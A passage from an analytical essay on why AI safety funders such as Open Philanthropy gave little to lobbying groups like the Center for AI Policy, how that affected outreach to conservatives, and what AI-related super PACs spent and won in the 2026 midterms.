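The grant to ARI dates from August 2024, ten months after Politico's investigation of the couple's influence in Washington, two months after Good Ventures announced its withdrawal from some areas, and one month after Open Philanthropy's exit grant to the Foundation for American Innovation. This timing fits poorly with the view that fear of exposure drove the couple out of lobbying.

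ARI had become a substantial lobbying operation by 2026. It had paid $980,000 to three outside firms, and in January it hired a fourth, whose two lobbyists were new to federal work. It had lobbied on several measures, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act and federal spending on AI. Legis1 places it in "a middle lane" between companies that want light rules and advocates who warn of existential risk. Green-Lowe similarly wrote that ARI had made moderate bills central to its brand, such as those giving more money to the federal agency that develops voluntary AI standards, and that this left CAIP free to push for compulsory rules.

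One large grant does not show a pattern of funding advocacy. Someone who searched the 158 AI grants that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025 found only three for policy work, none of them to a 501(c)(4). A reader quickly named five more policy grants, and the author conceded that searching for the word "policy" was a poor method. Those five grantees also appeared to be ordinary charities. But the page called these "featured grants", so a lobbying grant could be missing from the list. ARI remains the clearest known case of funded advocacy, and any explanation for the shortage of advocacy money has to account for it.

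### Fear of association

A government relations professional who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal suggested that press coverage had frightened donors, because journalists at Politico and elsewhere had linked advocacy groups to their funders in a way that made it riskier for any prominent person to fund federal policy work. The commenter did not know whether this had affected CAIP. Another commenter treated it as fact and accused funders of "buckling" under one or two hostile articles.

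The timing of funding for federal lobbying suggests that this was not the main reason. In 2024, the year after Politico's reporting, donors gave CAIP its six-figure cheques and Open Philanthropy funded ARI. CAIP lost its support in 2025, when journalists had become friendlier to AI safety advocates, according to Green-Lowe.

The list of funders who turned CAIP down doesn't fit the reputational explanation well either. MIRI has warned about human extinction for years, and Oliver Habryka believed that Open Philanthropy would no longer support it, so it had little respectability to lose by funding CAIP. One LTFF manager had almost the opposite worry, that CAIP would make its warnings about extinction vaguer to gain influence. But the refusals were not wholly independent. Some funders told Green-Lowe that third parties had described CAIP to them as a poor opportunity, so a few people's low opinion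 could have spread to the rest.

A weaker version of the explanation has better support. Green-Lowe published the email in which Open Philanthropy declined to fund CAIP. In it, Open Philanthropy described an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, because "heightened sensitivities and less favorable tax treatment make donor dollars scarce". It did not define "sensitivities", but reputation is an obvious candidate. Open Philanthropy also doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record better than expected but not strong enough. Concern about reputation seems to have raised the standard for every lobbying group, and Open Philanthropy judged that ARI met it and CAIP did not.

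Another commenter on the appeal suspected a financial motive. Many large funders have invested in AI companies or are close to people who have, and may avoid groups that would slow those companies down. This would also explain why Open Philanthropy preferred ARI's moderate proposals to CAIP's compulsory audits. The commenter was not confident in this explanation, and pointed out that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded CAIP.

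The press still publishes stories linking advocates to their backers. In September 2026 the *Washington Examiner* published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), about the backers of groups that warn about AI. Political funding for AI safety still grew that year, but much of it probably came from donors who minded such stories less, so we can infer little from it about more cautious donors.

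### Fear that advocacy will backfire

Funders can also worry that a lobbyist will harm the cause. A weak lobbyist may annoy an important office, help pass a bad law that lasts for decades, or make AI safety look like one party's project, whereas a weak research paper usually wastes only the money spent on it. A funder with this worry would demand unusually good leaders and prefer groups with modest proposals, even if nobody could find out who had paid.

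This explanation fits the record well. The former CAIP researcher found that few funders opposed advocacy outright, but that many expected "super-star level" leadership and staff with long experience in AI safety or Congress. CAIP had started with amateurs and asked for ambitious laws, while ARI asked for less. But a donor protecting their own reputation would have made the same choice, so the choice doesn't show which of the two motives donors had.

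Some funders also feared that an ineffective group would take up time Congress could have given to better ones. Green-Lowe estimated that an average congressional staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. He meant this as a reason to fund more advocates, but it also supports the funders' fear, since one bad meeting could use up all of that time. The former CAIP researcher replied that good events make offices more interested, and gave the example of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was invited to speak at CAIP's demonstration day and later attended other AI safety events. But Blumenthal was already interested in the issue, having co-written a framework for regulating AI in 2023.

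Doubts about Congress may explain the timing better. Some funders told Green-Lowe that politics no longer seemed an effective way to promote AI safety. Republicans had just won the White House and both chambers of Congress, and President Trump had cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI. A funder who thought a federal safety law was plausible in early 2024 could easily have thought it a poor bet a year later, even if their concern about reputation had not changed.

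### Who evaluates the grants

Green-Lowe's explanation was that researchers run the grantmaking teams and fund what they understand. He reviewed the public biographies of AI safety staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). He found one person with definite expertise in political advocacy, five close calls and ten people with a little political experience. He counted each close call as half an expert and each of the ten as 15 per cent of one, for a total of 5 experts. A similar calculation gave him 19 researchers, or almost four for every advocacy expert.

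The result depends heavily on the five people who were hard to classify. The ratio of researchers to advocacy experts falls to 2.2 if all five are counted as advocacy experts and rises to 8.6 if all are counted as researchers. Green-Lowe also counted recent graduates as researchers, and he could not include SFF's anonymous recommenders. Researchers outnumber advocates in every version, but that does not prove the researchers are biased. Researchers founded much of the field, so they would be common among both grantmakers and grantees even if every grant were decided fairly.

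Knowing little about Washington did not always stop funders from supporting lobbying groups. SFF had funded CAIP more than once, though one of its recommenders told CAIP, "I'm not a DC insider", and admitted to relying on what people in Washington said. Open Philanthropy approved the ARI grant in 2024 and decided against CAIP shortly before April 2025, when it hired the person Green-Lowe considered its first real governance expert.

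Inexperience among funders' advisers could still affect which advocates get money. Green-Lowe had heard that many of the outside advisers funders consulted were junior people, such as first-time congressional fellows, who might misjudge what a lobbyist had achieved. He also described a senior director at the Brookings Institution, with over 15 years in public advocacy, who negotiated with Open Philanthropy for several weeks about a communications project before it turned him or her down without a detailed explanation. That applicant clearly had political experience, though the project may have been weak.

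### Tax law

US tax law makes lobbying more expensive for donors to fund. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to an ordinary charity in 2026 saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs $658,750. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) aren't deductible, so it would receive only $658,750 at the same cost to the donor. The charity gets about one and a half times as much, but that difference is far too small to explain why lobbying received perhaps one dollar in forty.

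Legal restrictions come close to ruling out advocacy grants for some donors. Private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying and must closely supervise gifts to a 501(c)(4), so many foundations don't make such gifts. Many donor-advised funds and company matching schemes won't give to 501(c)(4) groups at all. The former CAIP researcher estimated that these channels carry about 38 per cent of American giving. The problem affected CAIP when it was setting up a charitable partner organisation. A private donor had promised the new organisation money, but delays at the tax authority held up the gift. SFF had also said it would put limits on its grants to 501(c)(4) groups.

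Moskovitz and Tuna already had a legal way to fund far more AI lobbying than they did, through the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The fund spent $77.5 million in 2023 and $58.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica, and the ARI grant was about 5 per cent of the 2024 total. The fund's other 2024 grants included $6.4 million for a criminal justice group and $2.5 million for the plant-based food industry, according to Grantable. Tax law can't explain how the fund divided its money, though it may explain why Longview's clients hesitated.

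### Unmeasured results and weak applicants

Nobody can observe how much a lobbying group has lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe. Green-Lowe complained that funders therefore judged informally. LTFF, for example, has an investigator score each application from −5 to +5 and approves those whose average score passes a threshold, but it has no common list of what earns points. One of its managers once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, so that a project that cut the risk by 0.01 per cent would score 100. No funder ever gave CAIP such a figure, and the manager later decided these calculations were too difficult to do properly.

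Green-Lowe wanted written scoring rules like those he had used to assess homelessness programmes, where a project might earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised. A grantmaker objected that advocates would then chase points, for instance by arranging hundreds of meetings with unimportant staff. The concern applies to CAIP's 406 meetings, since the count doesn't show who attended or what they did afterwards. Green-Lowe thought funders could simply score the quality of the meetings as well.

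Difficulty of measurement is a poor explanation for funders' preference for research because, as Green-Lowe argues, it is just as hard to say what a governance paper has done to prevent a catastrophe as it is to say what advocacy has done. CAIP produced visible results, as research does, including a complete model bill, so the visibility of papers does not explain the preference well either.

Weak applications better explain why funders refused CAIP. It had trouble with hiring and direction, and an LTFF manager who had worked at CAIP until February 2024 told Green-Lowe that it wasn't getting the results he was looking for. ARI got its funding, and other new advocacy groups started without obvious financial trouble. This is roughly what one would expect if funders were choosing between advocates rather than refusing them all.

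It does not explain why the total was so small. Open Philanthropy told CAIP that several advocacy organisations were now "doing great work" and that there were not enough donors to fund them all. Longview wrote that its donors could not fund all the promising opportunities it had in AI policy. Both may have been softening a rejection, but if they meant what they said, good advocates were short of money in 2025. Only months earlier, though, Luke Muehlhauser had described a shortage of good proposals from right-of-center groups.

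Both shortages could exist at once, because experienced advocates and willing donors have to find each other. The former CAIP researcher noted that the field had few junior jobs where people could learn to lobby, and that funders wanted leaders who had already lobbied. Open Philanthropy seemed open to funding an organisation that would train people to do so. In 2026 a British lobbyist with five or six years' experience and good government contacts wrote that they wanted to move into AI safety but had seen only one or two suitable openings in the previous six to twelve months.

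## Whether the caution cost advocates reach among conservatives

A shortage of experienced lobbyists hurts advocates most when they deal with the party in power, which from January 2025 was the Republican Party. To reach Republicans, AI safety advocates needed meetings with Republican offices, Republican sponsors for bills, messengers whom conservatives trusted, and some standing with the Trump administration. By late 2026 they had sponsors and some famous conservative allies, but senior administration officials were publicly attacking effective altruism.

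### Republican offices and bills

Advocates had some access to Republican offices before Good Ventures limited its right-of-center grants. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, noted in its report on Politico's investigation that two of the senators who had a Horizon fellow in 2023 were Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The Center for AI Policy also met staff from both parties. These contacts are weak evidence of support, since many offices will accept a free expert or a short meeting without agreeing with whoever offers it.

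Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, called work with conservative audiences urgent because most people in AI policy leaned left, whoever funded them. This is the best evidence that advocates were at a disadvantage with conservatives, but it makes Good Ventures' limits an unlikely cause. Muehlhauser also wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's AI money had gone to developing talent and to basic research. Many of the field's recruits came from effective altruism, and *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left. Years of recruiting from such a group would have produced a left-leaning profession even if Good Ventures had never turned down a conservative think tank.

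Funders may be partly to blame for that, because they helped decide where the field looked for recruits. But people hire from their own circles mostly out of habit, rather than fear for their reputations.

Advocates won the most important AI vote of 2025 despite the handicap. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove its version of the ban, on an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. All but one of the 53 Republican senators voted for removal, but not all of them opposed the ban. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for it, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. The amendment needed only four Republican votes to pass, because all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted for it.

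Republicans also had their own reasons to oppose the ban. Blackburn argued that it would let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. A week before the vote, the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that researches marriage and family life, published a poll on the ban. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reported that support was no higher than 20 per cent in any income group. The Senate vote therefore shows that many Republicans would side against AI companies, but not that safety advocates had persuaded them to. Trump then tried to achieve much the same result as the ban by executive order.

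In 2026 Republican lawmakers in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee introduced bills to make AI companies publish safety plans, which is close to what AI safety groups want. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) connected the bills to two nonprofits, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Both had registered lobbyists in each state before the bills appeared. Together they spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March. Encode also gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, who introduced the Utah bill days later. This doesn't prove that the groups wrote the bills or changed anyone's mind, and the Secure AI Project said that many officials had approached it first.

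Both groups had the kind of ties that conservative critics look for. Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. Encode's founder said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire. Republicans still sponsored the bills. The *Examiner* used the ties in a hostile story. The administration also tried to stop the state efforts, but it opposed state AI regulation regardless of who supported it.

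Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed an AI Bill of Rights that would, among other things, require a parent's permission before a child could use a companion chatbot. It passed the state senate, but the Republican speaker of the house would not give it a vote, according to Spitfire News. The party was divided over AI regulation, so even with Republican sponsors, advocates could lose to other Republicans.

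### Who paid for conservative voices

The Future of Life Institute recruited conservatives more openly than the other funders did. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, co-founded the nonprofit to reduce extreme risks from technology, and much of its money comes from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin donated in 2021. In January 2026 it brought about 90 people to New Orleans, including church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists and progressive organisers. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that even the least popular position the attendees considered won 94 per cent approval.

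*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has been signed by 908 people and 313 organisations. Its conservative signatories include Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. The institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), also mentions faith groups and conservative media voices. The institute separately paid for an $8 million advertising campaign, according to *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026).

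Signing a declaration doesn't commit anyone to much, but Bannon and Beck have large conservative audiences who are unlikely to read a paper from an AI safety think tank. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme *War Room*, also makes the case in language those audiences already use. In Dallas in September 2026, he described a data centre as an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants" (Smith 2026, *AI loses a Dallas debate*).

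The Future of Life Institute also funded conservative and religious institutions directly. Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) records support for a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project at the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that had published a poll unfavorable to the ban on state laws. The funder's *2025 Grants* lists this project and a faith-informed initiative in Utah. The funder also supports a project by the Institute for Security and Technology to bring religious leaders into debates about AI. The Institute for Family Studies may have published its poll before it received the grant, so the money does not necessarily explain its position.

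The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is the most direct test of whether other donors replaced Good Ventures, because it is the only conservative AI grantee known to have lost Good Ventures' support. In Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, Jaan Tallinn's recommenders set aside $777,000 for FAI's general support. That is about 80 per cent of what Good Ventures had paid FAI in two awards, and more than either award alone. The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality* reports that FAI also received a $1.7 million grant in 2024 from the Packard Foundation, which is best known for environmental and birth control work, so Good Ventures was not FAI's largest donor from outside the right.

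Established social conservative groups also began campaigning on AI. In March 2026 the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies, the American Principles Project and others launched the Alliance for a Better Future. They wanted to stop AI companies from winning "regulatory and legal amnesty", according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). In the alliance's founding statement, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*, its chairman, Tim Estes, said that conservative voters wanted strong guardrails. He objected to treating children and families as "fodder" for technology billionaires. Littlejohn's *Fighting for a Better Future* describes drawing existing social conservative institutions into a new effort on technology policy. These institutions had their own members, donors and reasons for distrusting technology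 companies, so they hardly needed AI safety funders to create them.

It is unclear who pays for the Alliance. Gage lists it as an ally of the industry's super PAC network, which seems to conflict with its founding statement. Either that classification is wrong or the group's election spending departed from the position it took at launch. Its budget is therefore doubtful evidence that anyone filled the gap Good Ventures left.

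Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, works with both parties. Former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, started the network, as the Institute for Family Studies noted in a news roundup. It had raised $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

| Recipient | Known or planned money | Donor |
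|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | $976,000 in 2023 and 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $777,000 in 2025 | Jaan Tallinn |
| Institute for Family Studies | $550,000 for its AI project | Future of Life Institute |
| Encode AI and the Secure AI Project | About $0.5 million each in 2025 | Jaan Tallinn |
| Alliance for a Better Future | At least $10 million planned for 2026 | Unclear |
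| Public First Action | $80 million by June 2026, for work with both parties | Anthropic ($40 million) and others |

By 2026, other donors were spending far more on conservative audiences than Good Ventures had ever given FAI, even without counting the Alliance. But most of this money came in 2025 or later, too late for a group that needed its first grant in the second half of 2024, and the table cannot include groups that nobody started. These donors also favoured children's safety, family life and election campaigns, so less would have been available to a conservative specialist in testing dangerous AI systems or in chip controls.

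### The administration's attacks on effective altruism

Advocates have had the least success with the Trump administration. In September 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, who leads the department, has accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

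These officials treat effective altruism as a source of AI "doom", the belief that advanced AI may well destroy humanity. Forlini suggests that opponents of regulation attack the movement to discredit wider worry about AI before it leads to laws. The administration fears losing ground to China, and fears that slower AI development would bring down a stock market lifted by AI shares. Effective altruists make an easy target because they are mostly left-leaning, male, white and highly educated, and some have supported open borders.

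Early in 2026 the Pentagon was also in a dispute with Anthropic, a company with many ties to effective altruism, over whether the military could use the company's AI for autonomous weapons.

Industry money gave officials another reason to be hostile. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* describes the Innovation Council, a group set up to promote Trump's AI agenda after his allies complained that the industry's political money was not exclusively supporting it. David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as Trump's AI adviser, quickly endorsed the group. A few more grants to conservative think tanks would have been small compared with a $100 million campaign.

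Conservative allies also did not protect the movement when it had them. In May 2026, Bannon and dozens of other Trump loyalists signed a letter urging the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. The Pentagon's attacks still came four months later. More conservative researchers in 2024 might have helped in quieter ways, such as by giving the new administration people to hire. But they seem unlikely to have stopped officials from attacking effective altruism when Bannon could not.

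If anything, the attacks justify some of the donors' caution, because they show that ties to effective altruism could become a liability in Washington. But they may have done less damage than officials hoped. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began.

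### Whether Moskovitz's money would have helped

We can't know what would have happened if Good Ventures had funded more conservative AI work earlier. The case for doing so is that trust takes years to build. The groups behind the Alliance for a Better Future were useful in 2026 because conservatives already knew them. A conservative AI policy group that opened in 2023 could have started building a reputation before Trump returned to office. It could also have trained young conservatives for government jobs, as Horizon did for a mostly left-leaning field.

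The caution may have cost advocates little reach among conservatives, who might have dismissed a group funded by Dustin Moskovitz as bought. Moskovitz gave $38 million to Future Forward, a super PAC that supported Kamala Harris for president, and conservative reporters regularly check AI groups' finances for his name. Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, a conservative organisation that tracks donations to nonprofits, wrote in 2021 that there was nothing inherently wrong with a conservative group taking liberal money, but that conservatives should be sceptical if the group then started "rushing to the left". A group that took Moskovitz's money and then asked for AI regulation would have fitted his description well.

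This suspicion has reached even Humans First, a group that grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety. It held town halls for both left and right in early 2026, but soon relaunched as a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called it a fake grassroots movement, partly because the Center for AI Safety had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer answered that Moskovitz had not given the Center money for several years, and that Humans First was independent before she joined. She said that "we have not taken any money from him" and that she did not know who he was.

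Funding that had ended years earlier and gone to a different organisation was therefore still enough to prompt an attack. This suggests that a direct grant to a conservative group would have been attacked, but also that Good Ventures did little to protect its past grantees by withdrawing.

The attack doesn't seem to have done much harm either. The *Examiner* was already quoting the attack on the day Humans First released the letter with more than 60 signatures. Even *The Dossier* conceded that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI might be genuine and had grown from years of their own commentary, arguing that effective altruists had "harvested" these views instead of creating them. On that account, conservative opposition to AI was already there for anyone to organise, which makes the lack of earlier grants look less important.

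Critics can hold a group's attempts to reach Republicans against it, and those who see every Republican hire as cover won't be satisfied by more of them. The *Examiner* also quoted the Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump advocacy group, which claimed that effective altruists had hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover". It put the movement's total spending at $5.9 billion over six years. That sum must include much besides AI, since Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending was at most a few hundred million dollars a year.

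In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (posting as garrison, 2026) argues that funders worry too much about this. He says groups will mostly accept money from a donor who also funds the other side, and notes that companies routinely give to both parties. He allows a possible exception for very prominent partisans, such as George Soros or Charles Koch.

Lovely also addressed the broader fear that partisan support turns the other party against an issue. He wrote that when a policy is popular, a politician who takes it up benefits and the issue does not suffer. His example was Flock cameras, which record passing cars' number plates. When the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders came out against them, many people on the right said they disliked Sanders but agreed with him. Lovely concluded that funding right-wing groups focused on AI risk was a good idea,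 because large audiences are often partisan and Trump would be the key decision-maker for two more years.

His argument about money seems right as far as it goes. FAI took grants from Good Ventures and Packard, and American Compass, a conservative think tank that is sceptical of free markets, took money from the Hewlett Foundation, which mostly funds liberal causes. The Hewlett Foundation's *American Compass* (2023) records $475,000 for one year. On a separate page, also titled *American Compass*, the foundation states openly that one project aimed to support the growth of right-of-center organisations. The funding did not keep American Compass out of conservative coalitions. Brad Littlejohn, who works there, chairs the policy council of the Alliance for a Better Future.

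But a group's willingness to accept money doesn't show that Republicans will trust it afterwards. A company that gives to both parties usually wants politicians to hear its case, while a think tank's value to its donor depends on whether people believe its conclusions are its own. Lovely also limited his argument to issues as prominent and popular as AI safety had become by November 2026. Fewer voters cared about AI safety in 2024, so a Republican who took it up then would have had less public support if a critic called the idea left-wing.

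Moskovitz only partly fits Lovely's exception. He is one of the Democratic Party's largest donors, and in 2023 conservative journalists were describing his network as the work of a left-wing billionaire. Yet most voters would not recognise his name as they would Soros's, and Kremer, who has spent years in conservative politics, said she did not know it. She had an obvious reason to distance herself from him, but the same claim about Soros would sound absurd. Moskovitz's name would mainly hurt a group's reputation among congressional staff, journalists and activists who investigate funding. Their opinion matters a great deal to a Washington think tank but less to a campaign aimed at voters.

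FAI is again the best test case. *The Daily Signal* listed Moskovitz's money in an article about left-leaning funding of groups that advise AI companies on elections, but it discussed FAI under the heading "Balance on the Right". Even a conservative outlet looking for liberal money counted the group as conservative. One case proves little, especially since FAI had a reputation and a range of donors before Good Ventures supported it.

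The effect of a grant also depends on how much of the group's budget it pays for. Suppose a conservative group has $1 million from other donors, Good Ventures offers another $500,000, and the group's reach grows in proportion to its budget. If nobody minds where the money came from, the grant increases the group's reach by half. If some Republican offices stop listening because of the funding source, the group still gains reach as long as it loses fewer than a third of them, since 1.5 × ⅔ = 1. A new group that could not open without Good Ventures has no audience to lose, so it gains reach if any office listens.

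A new group is also the easiest to dismiss as a front, because Good Ventures would be almost its only donor. The calculation also leaves out harm to other groups. If critics used the grant to discredit ten other conservative groups that had never taken Moskovitz's money, it could hurt the cause overall even if it helped the grantee. The strongest arrangement would probably have been several donors, at least one of them conservative, with Good Ventures supplying a minority of the money. Muehlhauser's practice of referring right-of-center groups to other donors was a step towards this, although Good Ventures' own reluctance made it necessary.

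### Which came first

Some conservative hostility to Open Philanthropy came before the 2024 limits, so the limits can't explain it. Good Ventures paid for FAI's AI work in June 2023, so it was evidently still open to some conservative advocacy. That October, after Politico's investigation, the Daily Caller News Foundation described Open Philanthropy as part of a left-wing billionaire's "vast network" to shape AI policy. The same month, Miguel (2023), in the right-wing magazine *The New American*, accused Open Philanthropy of using fear to justify more government control, a tactic from "the authoritarian playbook". Miguel pointed to its $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety. Good Ventures announced its withdrawal eight months later, and FAI's exit grant followed in July 2024.

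That July the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it said hindered innovation. The party had therefore committed to undoing the main federal AI safety measure before a refusal by Good Ventures could have had much effect on conservative opinion.

Given this order of events, conservative hostility may have caused some of the caution. A donor who had just read his grants described as a left-wing plot might well conclude that he was the wrong person to fund groups on the right. Nobody at Good Ventures has given this as the reason, but it fits Muehlhauser's statement that the foundation did not consider itself "the right funder" for such work.

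The limits were in place early enough that they could have contributed to the attacks of 2026, but the content of the attacks makes this unlikely. The *Examiner*, *The Dossier* and the Bull Moose Project all objected to money that Moskovitz or other effective altruists had given, or to people who had worked for them. None complained that Moskovitz had refused to fund conservatives. More grants would have given these critics more to criticize, though more conservatives might also have been willing to answer them.

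Funders' caution most plausibly reduced advocates' reach among conservatives between the middle of 2024 and the end of 2025. In those eighteen months the new administration hired its AI staff, cancelled Biden's order and wrote its own AI policy, while most of the other money for conservative groups had yet to arrive. A right-of-center organisation with a secure budget in 2024 might have had people ready to apply for those jobs or advise those who got them. The evidence does not support a stronger claim. It does not show that the funding limits turned the administration against AI safety, and Republican votes and bill sponsorships in 2025 and 2026 show that the limits did not close the party to advocates. Estimating the lost reach would require knowing which right-of-center applicants Good Ventures refused, who else funded them, and what those without other funding did instead. Coefficient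 Giving probably has much of that information in its grant files.

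## What donors who accepted political exposure achieved in 2026

In 2026 other donors accepted the political exposure that Good Ventures had tried to limit. They paid for election advertising through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, and federal filings made many of their names public. That November's midterm elections are a partial test of what donors can achieve by accepting this exposure.

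### Who spent what

The Public First network was the largest on the safety side. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit finances two PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. The network wants binding rules for the leading AI companies, according to Gage.

By 1 December, Jobs and Democracy had spent $18.49 million on campaigns, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles federal filings. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) puts the Republican committee's spending at $7.88 million. About 80 per cent of the money the two committees had raised by the end of September came from Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Anthropic announced its own gifts, but a spokesman for the network said that $20 million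 from the company was only for educating the public about AI policy, so it is unclear how much of Anthropic's money paid for campaigns.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mostly attacked candidates instead of supporting them. Gage calls them "AI Populists" because they object less to the technology than to the people who control it. Guardrails draws on AI company employees and on unions of teachers and professors. It had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, as Curi reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026). Tomorrow Together's leaders are Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Not all of this money is AI safety money in the way Good Ventures' grants were, since a teachers' union may have different worries about AI.

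The opposing group, Leading the Future, wants one federal law to override the states' AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman together gave another $25 million.

As of 6 November, Gage counted $44.4 million of spending by safety and populist super PACs and $27.9 million by the industry side. The industry figure may be low, since Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' political spending, credits Leading the Future's network alone with $37.6 million, which would make the two sides much closer. Curi's figure for AI safety groups and individual donors, $48 million, is slightly higher than Gage's, perhaps because it includes individuals' own donations. The committees' post-election reports were due on 3 December, so these totals may change a little.

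The sums are much larger than those spent on earlier advocacy. Public First's Democratic committee spent $15.03 million on one primary candidate, enough to fund the Center for AI Policy for more than nine years.

### Who won

Gage reports that Public First's Democratic candidates won and most of its Republican candidates lost. The Democrats were Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. The Republicans who lost were Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the only one of its Republicans who won.

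The same record looks different when sorted by money.

| What Public First's two super PACs paid for | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Support for Alex Bores (Democrat) | $15.03M | Lost his primary in June |
| Support for Poindexter and Brooks, and opposition to Rutinel's Republican opponent | $1.43M | Democrats won all three seats |
| Support for Valerie Foushee and Colin Allred (Democrats) | $2.02M | Not in Gage's list |
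| Support for De La Cruz, Marques, Mealer and Singer (Republicans) | $4.21M | All lost in November |
| Support for Ricketts (Republican) | $0.26M | Won |
| Support for Celeste Maloy, Kevin Hern and John Cowan (Republicans) | $2.57M | Not in Gage's list |
| Opposition to two other Republicans | $0.84M | Not in Gage's list |

The Democratic committee spent 81 per cent of its money on a candidate who lost and less than 8 per cent on the three races in the table that Democrats won in November. It reported no spending on Wiener. On the Republican side, a third of the money went to three candidates whom Gage does not mention, so "mostly lost" applies to the best-known races, not the whole programme.

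Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, was the network's biggest bet. According to *Fortune* (2026), the safety super PACs together spent $19 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who took 39 per cent of the vote and then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told *Fortune* that Public First had wanted to be able to say it elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". Bores's loss denied Public First that claim, but Leading the Future did not keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat.

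Bores told The Intercept that the spending had helped "elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That is plausible, though a losing candidate has reason to say so. Lasher's pledge is better evidence. If both leading candidates end up promising the same policy, a donor who cares only about policy has lost very little, but it's hard to tell whether the $19 million influenced Lasher's pledge. He may have agreed with Bores all along, or made the pledge because New York Democrats supported the policy.

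All six candidates that Tomorrow Together attacked lost, as did all five that Guardrails attacked in the general election. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the "11 for 11" that Gage reports covers ten people, nine of them Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, whose defeat is the most interesting because a good year for Democrats can't explain it.

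Leading the Future lost the three competitive general election races that Gage counts, including a Senate race in South Carolina. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). But the two networks took opposite sides in Florida's 25th district in November, and the industry-funded Leading the Future won. It supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Public First's Republican, Singer.

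### How much the money explains

Democrats won nearly all the close races, so a donor who had picked Democrats in competitive seats at random would have backed mostly winners. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expected the party to end up with as many as 261 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, by some measures its best result since Watergate.

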